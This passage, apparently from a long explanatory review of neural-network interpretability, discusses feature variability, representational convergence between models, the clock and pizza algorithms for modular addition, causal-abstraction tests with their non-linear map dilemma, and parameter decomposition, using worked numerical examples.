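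The results also vary from run to run. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, the runs often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones tend not to. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat the features as one valid approximate decomposition, not the true one. The features are often not identifiable, because the activations do not determine a unique set.

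Researchers have since developed methods that take more of the network into account. For example, a transcoder learns to predict a network component's output from that component's input, so its features have to capture how the component transforms its input, not just the activations at one point. Chughtai and Bushnaq thought this was a step in the right direction, but agreed with a commenter that the features of standard transcoders could still represent patterns in the data rather than variables of the network, or that a transcoder could learn a single feature for "red square" instead of separate features for "red" and "square".

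### Why do different networks agree?

Although a network's representation can vary this freely, separately trained networks often have a good deal in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality. Their main evidence was that as image models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model increasingly represent the same things as similar.

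They measured this with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest activations in the image model, and for its caption, the ten other captions with the closest activations in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about $10/1023$, or 0.01. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, obtained 0.135 for one pair of models, so the two models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. That is much more than chance would produce, but still far from a common representation.

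Huh and colleagues had also compared the similarities among all inputs, near and far. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that such global measures tend to rise with a network's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Wider networks produce more similarity by chance, and deeper ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and calculated how high a score chance alone would produce. On one global measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. When agreement was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

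The adder shows how this is possible. If $G$ had doubled the first price instead of multiplying it by 10, bill A would have been 2 away from B and 3 away from C. The distances would have changed, but B would still have been A's nearest neighbour.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbourhoods match in detail. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may pick another car as the nearest neighbour of a car because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the image model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model may pick a caption about the same make. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the ten nearest items out of millions are much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so the larger test requires finer agreement. The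 two results are compatible, since Koepke and colleagues also found that the score stays stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection, and they accept that the models share coarse categories.

It is not yet clear whether there is also global agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the pattern of relations among inputs from the distances between them. According to Shi and colleagues, it reports that the pattern also converges globally, as measured by the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the local one. They also criticise Gröger and colleagues' correction because it works on the best match among all pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, global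 similarity still increased with the size of the language model after correction.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. The word may be fair for coarse categories, but it is not fair for fine structure, given the results of Koepke and colleagues.

Networks' representations could in principle differ, so the agreement that does exist needs an explanation. Braun and colleagues suggest that networks may come to resemble one another because training favours solutions that are robust to noise in the weights. Lampinen and colleagues mention a less interesting possibility, that all networks learn the easiest features and these dominate every comparison. Agreement between two networks would then be weak evidence about the harder things each one computes.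 These explanations are difficult to tell apart with a measure that gives most weight to the highest-variance features.

Even if two models' activations shared exactly the same pattern, that would not settle what the pattern represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that this also requires studying the pattern's role in the whole system. For example, an image model and a language model may both group cars together, but the grouping doesn't show how either model uses it.

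## Can two networks share a representation and compute differently?

Marr held that one representation often allows several algorithms. The best-studied possible example in trained networks is addition modulo $p$, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. Clock arithmetic uses $p = 12$, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

The networks start with no information about the order of the numbers. During training they learn an embedding for each number, which is a list of activations that stands for it. When researchers plot these embeddings, they often find the numbers arranged in circles, with the number $a$ at the point

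$$(\cos wa, \sin wa) \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. If $k$ is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours, and if $k$ is 5, each number is five places further round than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

### Reading a procedure from the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to add modulo 113. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors for the different inputs, with weights that depend on the inputs, and a layer of ReLU units processes the result. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised them, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right.

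To find out how it did so, the researchers broke the embeddings down into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later layers used five of them. The researchers then examined the weights between the ReLU units and the output, where the network gives every possible answer a score and chooses the highest. These weights responded to just ten directions in the units' activations, two for each frequency. Along each direction, the activations closely followed either $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$, which explained between 93 and 98 per cent of their variance. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

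$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

For each frequency, the output weights then give a candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is 1 if $c$ is correct. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. But different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so adding the five scores widens the gap between the correct answer and the others. A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's actual scores.

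The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 ReLU units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the network remained just as accurate. When they removed the ten directions from the activations, it did worse than guessing. These experiments are strong evidence that the network produces the cosine and sine of the sum. They are weaker evidence of how it does so, because the identities require multiplication, and neither ReLU units nor the attention layer simply multiplies two inputs.

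### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two transformers that add modulo 59. One had standard attention. The other had fixed attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight, so its later layers receive little more than the sum of the two embeddings. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but Zhong and colleagues argue that the networks used different procedures, which they call the clock and the pizza.

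The difference can be seen on a 12-hour dial, where each hour is 30 degrees. If angles are measured from 12 o'clock and coordinates are written as (cosine, sine), 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5). Both procedures start from these two points to add 3 and 5.

The clock procedure multiplies coordinates using the identities above. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the sine is 1 × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = −0.87. The point (−0.5, −0.87) lies at 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock.

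The pizza procedure averages the two points. Their midpoint is (−0.43, 0.75), which lies inside the circle at 120 degrees, 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 240 degrees, so the answer is again 8. In general, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies at half the sum of the two angles, or in the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. For example, the midpoint of 3 and 11 lies at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210, which is half the sum of 90 and 330. Doubling either 30 or 210 gives the same direction, 60 degrees, which corresponds to the correct answer, 2.

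ReLU units can double an angle approximately. A pair of them can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and for any angle $t$,

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

A similar formula gives the sine. For 3 + 5, these approximations give an angle of about 243 degrees instead of 240, which is still closest to the angle for 8.

The pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no direction. The same is true for 2 and 8 and for 3 and 9, though the three sums are different. The clock procedure still works for these pairs. Multiplying the coordinates of 1 and 7, for example, gives a point at 240 degrees.

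A network can get around this by using circles with other frequencies. This doesn't fully work with 12 hours, because every frequency either puts 1 and 7 opposite each other or puts the sums 2 and 8 at the same point. When $p$ is 59, however, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. The main circles in Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For the numbers 0 and 26, the midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre of the first circle, but 0.53 and 0.34 from the centres of the other two.

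### Tests that separated the two networks

The procedures also produce different scores. For one frequency, they are

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

With the pizza procedure, the correct answer's score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with a quantity they called distance irrelevance. They took the spread of correct answers' scores among input pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, as expected for the pizza procedure.

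Another test, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of slightly changing each embedding. The pizza procedure uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect. In the clock procedure, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other.

| Test | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
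| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also tested each network with only one of its circles at a time. With one circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it was zero when the inputs were certain distances apart. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on this distance. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores from each main circle, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

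These results are good evidence that the fixed-attention network is a pizza. The evidence that the standard network is a clock is weaker. Under the clock formula, gradient symmetricity should average 0 over all pairs, but the standard network averages 33 per cent. A good fit to the clock formula is not conclusive by itself, even one as good as the 95 per cent Nanda and colleagues found, because the formula can also explain three-quarters of the variance in a pizza's scores.

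To see what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with mixtures of fixed and standard attention. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to be pizzas, and networks with mostly standard attention tended to be clocks. Wider networks needed more standard attention to become clocks. The researchers' explanation was that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. With 1,024 units of width, they found a pizza with fully standard attention. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, using different procedures on different circles. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their procedures for later study.

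### Are they one algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accept that clocks and pizzas can be different circuits but consider them versions of one algorithm. They base that algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify an hour on a 12-hour dial. For example, 3 + 5 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, and 8 is the only hour with those remainders. A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, so they propose an approximate version. Each unit responds to a group of answers close together on its circle, and the network outputs the answer that the groups for different frequencies have in common.

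They compare this with breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points by visiting the nearest ones first. Programmers can implement it with different data structures and still call it the same algorithm. Similarly, on this view, a clock and a pizza are two ways of finding which group the answer belongs to.

McCracken and colleagues suggest that the shared solution belongs to Marr's computational level. This seems wrong, because a network that memorised all 3,481 sums modulo 59 would compute the same function without using remainders or groups. Their theory describes a way of adding, so it belongs to the algorithmic level, though it leaves out more detail than the descriptions of the clock and the pizza.

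A later paper by several of the same researchers makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with fixed and standard attention do not differ even in their circuits. McCracken and colleagues had found that the total input to a first-layer unit is usually close to $\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi')$, where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are constants called phases. If the phases are equal, this becomes

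$$2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)$$

which is twice the midpoint's coordinate in some direction. A layer made of such units can therefore use only the midpoint, as in the pizza procedure.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock. For the units of one frequency, two directions explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the inputs. The points filled a disc, as midpoints do, instead of lying on the edge of a circle, as expected in a clock. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". However, in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, rather than added or averaged, the units have unequal phases and represent both points, so their inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

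They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. They then compared the distributions of these pairs across designs, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Fixed and standard attention were only 0.03 apart, while the side-by-side design was 0.20 from fixed attention and 0.17 from standard attention.

However, the same paper reports that networks with fixed and standard attention were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, which it classes as a very strong difference. That makes its statement that they are very close under all metrics hard to accept. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that neither of Zhong and colleagues' tests always separates the two designs. They also report that some units in networks with standard attention respond partly to the sum $a+b$ itself, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity.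 So attention may do a little of the multiplication that the clock requires.

The disc is strong evidence that the network they downloaded is not a pure clock. But a network can rely on directions that explain very little variance, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with their hard feature, so the remaining 1 per cent may still matter. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that a standard network can score high on distance irrelevance partly because its frequencies compensate for one another. That cannot fully explain Zhong and colleagues' standard network, because its accuracy did not depend on distance even with one circle. Networks probably fall along a range, with pizzas at one end and mixtures of the two procedures towards the other.

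### How different are the two procedures?

A related result makes them harder to distinguish. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks that add the two embeddings and pass the sum to a hidden layer. In a network of 512 units trained to add modulo 23, they found that each unit's output phase was twice its input phase. A unit that responds to midpoints in one direction therefore raises the scores of answers at twice that angle, as the pizza procedure requires. Each unit's contribution is noisy, but the units' phases are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels.

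For their mathematical analysis, He and colleagues mainly used units that square their input in place of ReLU units. Squaring also doubles angles. If we write the points on the circle as complex numbers, the square of their sum is

$$\left(e^{iwa} + e^{iwb}\right)^2 = 2e^{iw(a+b)} + e^{2iwa} + e^{2iwb}$$

The first term on the right is twice the clock's answer. The other two are by-products that each depend on only one input. For 3 + 5, the by-products add up to a point at 240 degrees and strengthen the correct answer. For 1 + 7, both lie at 60 degrees, opposite the correct answer, and cancel it completely. With squaring units, the pizza procedure carries out the clock's multiplication but does not remove the by-products. One could call this a different algorithm or a rough version of the same one.

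Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take the second view. They treat modular addition as a map from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers, and propose that all the designs approximate this map through different intermediate representations. But any network that adds correctly must compute this map, so sharing it shows only that the networks perform the same task. A theory at the algorithmic level is supposed to describe how they get from the inputs to the answers. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, an earlier version of the work by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, concluded only that the clock's and the pizza's representations are equivalent. That claim is easier to defend, because two networks could have equivalent representations at one layer and still process them differently afterwards.

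Whatever trained networks do, the dial shows that the embeddings alone don't determine the procedure, since the clock and pizza procedures can start from the same points. They differ from the next step on, where the clock produces a point on the circle and the pizza produces a midpoint inside it. So they share a representation of the inputs but not of the intermediate results, and a researcher who looked only at the embeddings could not tell them apart.

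### How many algorithms are there?

Researchers still differ on what counts as a separate algorithm. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, describes the clock and the pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues for a single algorithm that combines rotations on a circle. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, distinguish the algorithm from the circuit that implements it. They changed how they trained a network, which increased the effective number of units in its first hidden layer from about 154 to 254 out of 256, and they still considered the algorithm the same. But they treat the pizza as an alternative computation, which they did not find in their networks.

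The count can also depend on how researchers expect a network to represent its inputs. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested an algorithm fundamentally different from addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* argues that this was an artefact of arranging the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each number from 1 to 6 has its own exponent. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3. The fifth power of 3 is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they saw only a few frequencies, and the network's procedure turned out to be addition on a circle. This is the reverse of the clock and the pizza, because a familiar process is working on a new representation.

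Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that one must choose a level of abstraction before asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, and that ignoring the level leads to pathological definitions of sameness. In one experiment, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sorted the list first, and the other two looked for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each procedure and measured how hard it was to distinguish the procedures by their networks' representations, where a score of 1 would mean that two procedures were indistinguishable. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Whether the six procedures count as six algorithms or two depends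 on whether one is interested in the exact steps or the general strategy.

Whether it is useful to count the clock and the pizza as one algorithm or two likewise depends on what one wants to explain. An engineer who plans to remove all but one of a network's circles needs to distinguish them, because a pizza will fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the remaining circle and a clock will not. Someone who only wants to know why the network's weights are full of waves can treat the two as one. But whether attention in a given network multiplies the coordinates or only averages the points is a question of fact, and researchers who count algorithms differently can still answer it by experiment.

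## Can a network's algorithm be identified without assumptions about how it represents things?

Researchers who want to show that a network uses a particular algorithm need a test that the wrong algorithm would fail. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, proposed one that relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more complicated one. Their test has three steps:

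1. Propose an algorithm and list its intermediate variables.
2. Choose an alignment, which says which of the network's internal states correspond to each variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs. On the first input, replace the state that corresponds to one variable with the state from the second input, and let the network finish. Then check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

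Researchers call the swap an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the output matches for every swap, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network, and people say informally that the network implements it.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained words such as "every" and "not every". The network that was right on about 88 per cent of new cases partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm for the task, while the one that was right on about 46 per cent did not.

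### One swap by hand

One example is a network that adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$. Its first hidden unit computes $x+y$, its second copies $z$, and its output unit adds the two. The proposed algorithm adds the first two digits and then adds the third, so its intermediate sum corresponds to the first hidden unit.

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
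| 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 3 with the first unit from 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so it passes. But a rival that adds the last two digits first would also pass, because if we align its intermediate sum with the same unit, it predicts 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. If the second input is instead 4, 5 and 7, the rival predicts 13, but the network still produces 12. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and the test requires a match for every pair of inputs.

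Networks often spread a variable over many units, so swapping single units may miss it. The general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) handles this with an alignment map, an invertible function that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. The experimenter swaps one or more of these coordinates and converts the result back into activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map step by step to make the swaps match the algorithm as often as possible.

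A second adder has three hidden units that copy $x$, $y$ and $z$, and an output unit that adds all three at once. No unit holds $x+y$, but a map can describe the first two units by their sum and their difference. For inputs 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 3 and the difference is −1. If we replace the sum with 9 and keep the difference, the two units become 4 and 5, and the output is 12, the same result as the first algorithm gives. The match holds for every pair of inputs. If the map instead uses the sum and difference of the last two units, the rival algorithm also passes every swap. Both algorithms therefore count as abstractions of the network, even though it adds the digits in neither order.

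The test assesses a hypothesis about representation (the alignment map) together with a hypothesis about process (the algorithm). How much it reveals about the process depends on which maps it allows.

### What if any map is allowed?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

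- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

A contrived algorithm for adding three digits illustrates why the theorem holds. It stores whether the first digit is odd, and later checks this stored value against the digit. If the two match, it outputs the sum. Otherwise it outputs 100. They always match unless someone intervenes, so the algorithm adds correctly. If someone replaces the stored value with the one from 4, 5 and 6 while the algorithm is adding 1, 2 and 3, it should output 100, because 1 is odd and 4 is even.

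The three-unit adder does nothing like this, but it passes with a suitable map. The map can describe the activations for 1, 2 and 3 by the coordinates (123, 123, 123), so that each coordinate contains the whole input, and those for 4, 5 and 6 by (456, 456, 456). Swapping the first coordinate gives (456, 123, 123). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map's designer is free to assign it the activations (100, 0, 0). The network adds these and outputs 100, as predicted. The map compares the note with the digit and selects the answer, while the network only adds three numbers. Sutter and colleagues use the same trick in their proof. The trick is close to Anderson's mimicry theorem, except that here the translation can supply the process as well as the code.

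Much simpler maps can also turn one algorithm into another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that receives two pairs of binary digits. It checks whether each pair matches, and then whether the two results agree. A second circuit checks the first pair, then works out the final answer from all four digits without a separate result for the second pair. An observer can still recover that result, because the second pair matches exactly when the first pair's result equals the final answer. Recoding the second circuit in this way turns it into the first.

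Philosophers faced this problem long before neural networks. Some proposed that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping makes the system's states follow the computation's steps, but many philosophers came to accept a series of arguments that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues want to restrict which mappings are allowed, and suggest judging them by how well they help us generalise and predict. They also warn that allowing too many mappings would allow too many claims about representation, since what a state represents depends partly on the algorithm it is part of.

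### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn one. They used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. In each test sentence, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm records the giver in a variable and outputs the other person's name.

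With a flexible non-linear map, models with random weights scored 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy at every size, although they couldn't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but its score with the map was nearly perfect throughout training. Random weights tend to preserve information about the input, so a flexible map can find the names in the activations and rearrange them to produce the right one.

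Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed its performance during training. They can't use the trick with the silly algorithm, because a swap through a linear map always has the form

$$h' = h + P(s - h)$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the activations for the first and second input, and $P$ is a single table of numbers that applies to every pair. The silly algorithm would need replacing the digit 1 with 2, 3 or 4 to change the adder's output by 94, 0 and 94. If a linear map produces a change of 94 for the first replacement, it produces 188 and 282 for the others.

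Restricting the maps in this way assumes that the network stores each variable along its own direction in activation space, or in its own flat subspace. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. It seems to hold for many variables, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks, including recurrent networks that store sequences, represent information non-linearly. For such a network, a linear test could reject the correct algorithm.

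They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss what a network does, unrestricted maps make the test worthless, and nobody has a principled way to choose something in between. In one experiment, they trained a small network to compare two pairs of inputs, much like Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately matched the early layers well and the third layer badly. With non-linear maps, it matched every layer almost perfectly. A researcher could take the first result to mean that the third layer no longer has separate results for the two pairs, or that it stores them non-linearly. The second result doesn't show which reading is right, because the most flexible maps scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network.

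### Linear maps can mislead too

A year later, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can also make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. They studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. A natural algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. Under this algorithm, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

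Rotations of the activations had failed to find this variable, but a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced the predicted answers with high accuracy. But the map worked in a plane of the activations where one direction distinguished sums with a carry from sums without, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the model's answer by ten. The map turned differences along the first direction into changes along the second. When the researchers removed the whole plane from the activations, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They could also link the carry direction to changes other than ten, which is hard to explain if the map had found the model's own procedure for carrying.

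The removal experiment isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A second case avoids this doubt. In Pythia, Sutter and colleagues found a linear map under which swapping the gender of a sentence's subject made the next verb singular or plural. English has no such rule, so using one would not help a competent model. Unlike in the earlier example of tense, the network may ordinarily use both directions, but for different purposes.

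### How many explanations does a tiny network have?

The three-digit adder had two perfect explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the perfect explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that gives the right answers by itself, and then asked which logic gate each unit in it could be. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units that pass the swap test for its variables.

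| Strategy | What they searched | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | All circuits in the network | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each |
| Algorithm first | Alignments for two algorithms | 159 alignments, including some for each algorithm |

A network with six hidden units had more than 45,000 explanations by the circuit-first strategy alone. Many of them were incompatible, because they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the other strategy. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one.

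XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, though the decline was no longer clear beyond four functions. The problem persisted on a larger task. When they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

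Some variety reflects real differences between networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks that all learned to track, with perfect accuracy, whether a sequence had so far contained an odd number of 1s. The smallest group of units that could be swapped successfully more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Swaps could therefore distinguish networks that behaviour alone could not.

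### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that having several valid explanations of a network doesn't matter, as long as each one lets people predict and control it. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. The choice between the two orders of addition in the three-unit adder seems equally harmless, since each algorithm, with its own map, predicts every swap correctly, and their predictions never conflict.

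If Llama really used that plane for the carry variable, removing the plane should have spoiled many sums, but it barely affected them. Someone who only wants to lower an answer by ten can still use the map, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of damaging that part of the network.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found circuits that had different parts but were interchangeable in what they did. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices an analyst has to make, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results are compatible, because one search varied the data and the other varied the method. But nobody can assume two circuits are equivalent without testing them, which matters if a company submits one to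 a regulator as evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons in three families of language models were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Narrowing the choice

One way to narrow the choice is to limit the map. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map before the test, so that each variable of the simplified network is one of the original activations. Such a map cannot do any of the computation itself, but the method then assumes that individual units are the right variables. A less strict approach is to ask how complex a map has to be before the algorithm matches. In the Pythia experiments, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, which suggests that the model was learning to do computation that the map had done at first. Still, no level of complexity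 marks the point where a map stops finding a variable and starts computing it. Researchers had the same debate about complex probes and never settled it.

Tests on new inputs are more decisive against maps that memorise. In their main experiment, Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences, but the names in them could have appeared in training. When they used entirely new names, the map for the untrained model failed, while the map for the trained model still worked perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the trained model has something the untrained one lacks. But the map for the carry variable also worked on sums that were not in its training data, so success on new inputs does not rule out a spurious link between two real directions.

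Other researchers decompose a network's weights instead of its activations, partly because activations alone don't show what later layers use. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes the full list of weights $\theta^*$ as a sum of components:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

For any given input, a network built from only a few of the components should give almost the same output as the original. A layer that doubles its first input and triples its second shows the idea:

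$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix}$$

When the second input is 0, the layer works without the second component. Two equal halves would also add up to the original weights, but the layer would need both halves for every input, so the method selects the first split.

A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, made the approach practical for larger networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The resulting components were about as easy to interpret as features from activation-based methods, and a single concept was less likely to be split across many components.

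A decomposition cannot add a lookup table, as an unrestricted map can, because its components must sum to the network's actual weights. It still assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by adding weights and that few of them matter for any one input. The result also depends on the data. If neither input in the example were ever 0, the layer would always need both components, and the method would have no basis for separating doubling from tripling.

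## How much of a neural network can be explained at one level alone?

A researcher who tests an algorithm against a network's activations is working at two levels. Using only one would be simpler. Some researchers predict a network's behaviour from its training task, without looking inside. Others try to understand a device from a complete record of its parts.

### Starting from the task

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked what this objective alone implies about a model's mistakes. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where its probability should make no difference.

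Ku and colleagues report two of the results for GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher, it was right 51 per cent of the time if the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time if the answer was an improbable sequence of words. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time for lists of 30 letters, but only 17 per cent of the time for lists of 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text.

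Bayes' rule gives the reasoning behind the prediction. If $c$ is a coded message and $m$ is a possible original, then

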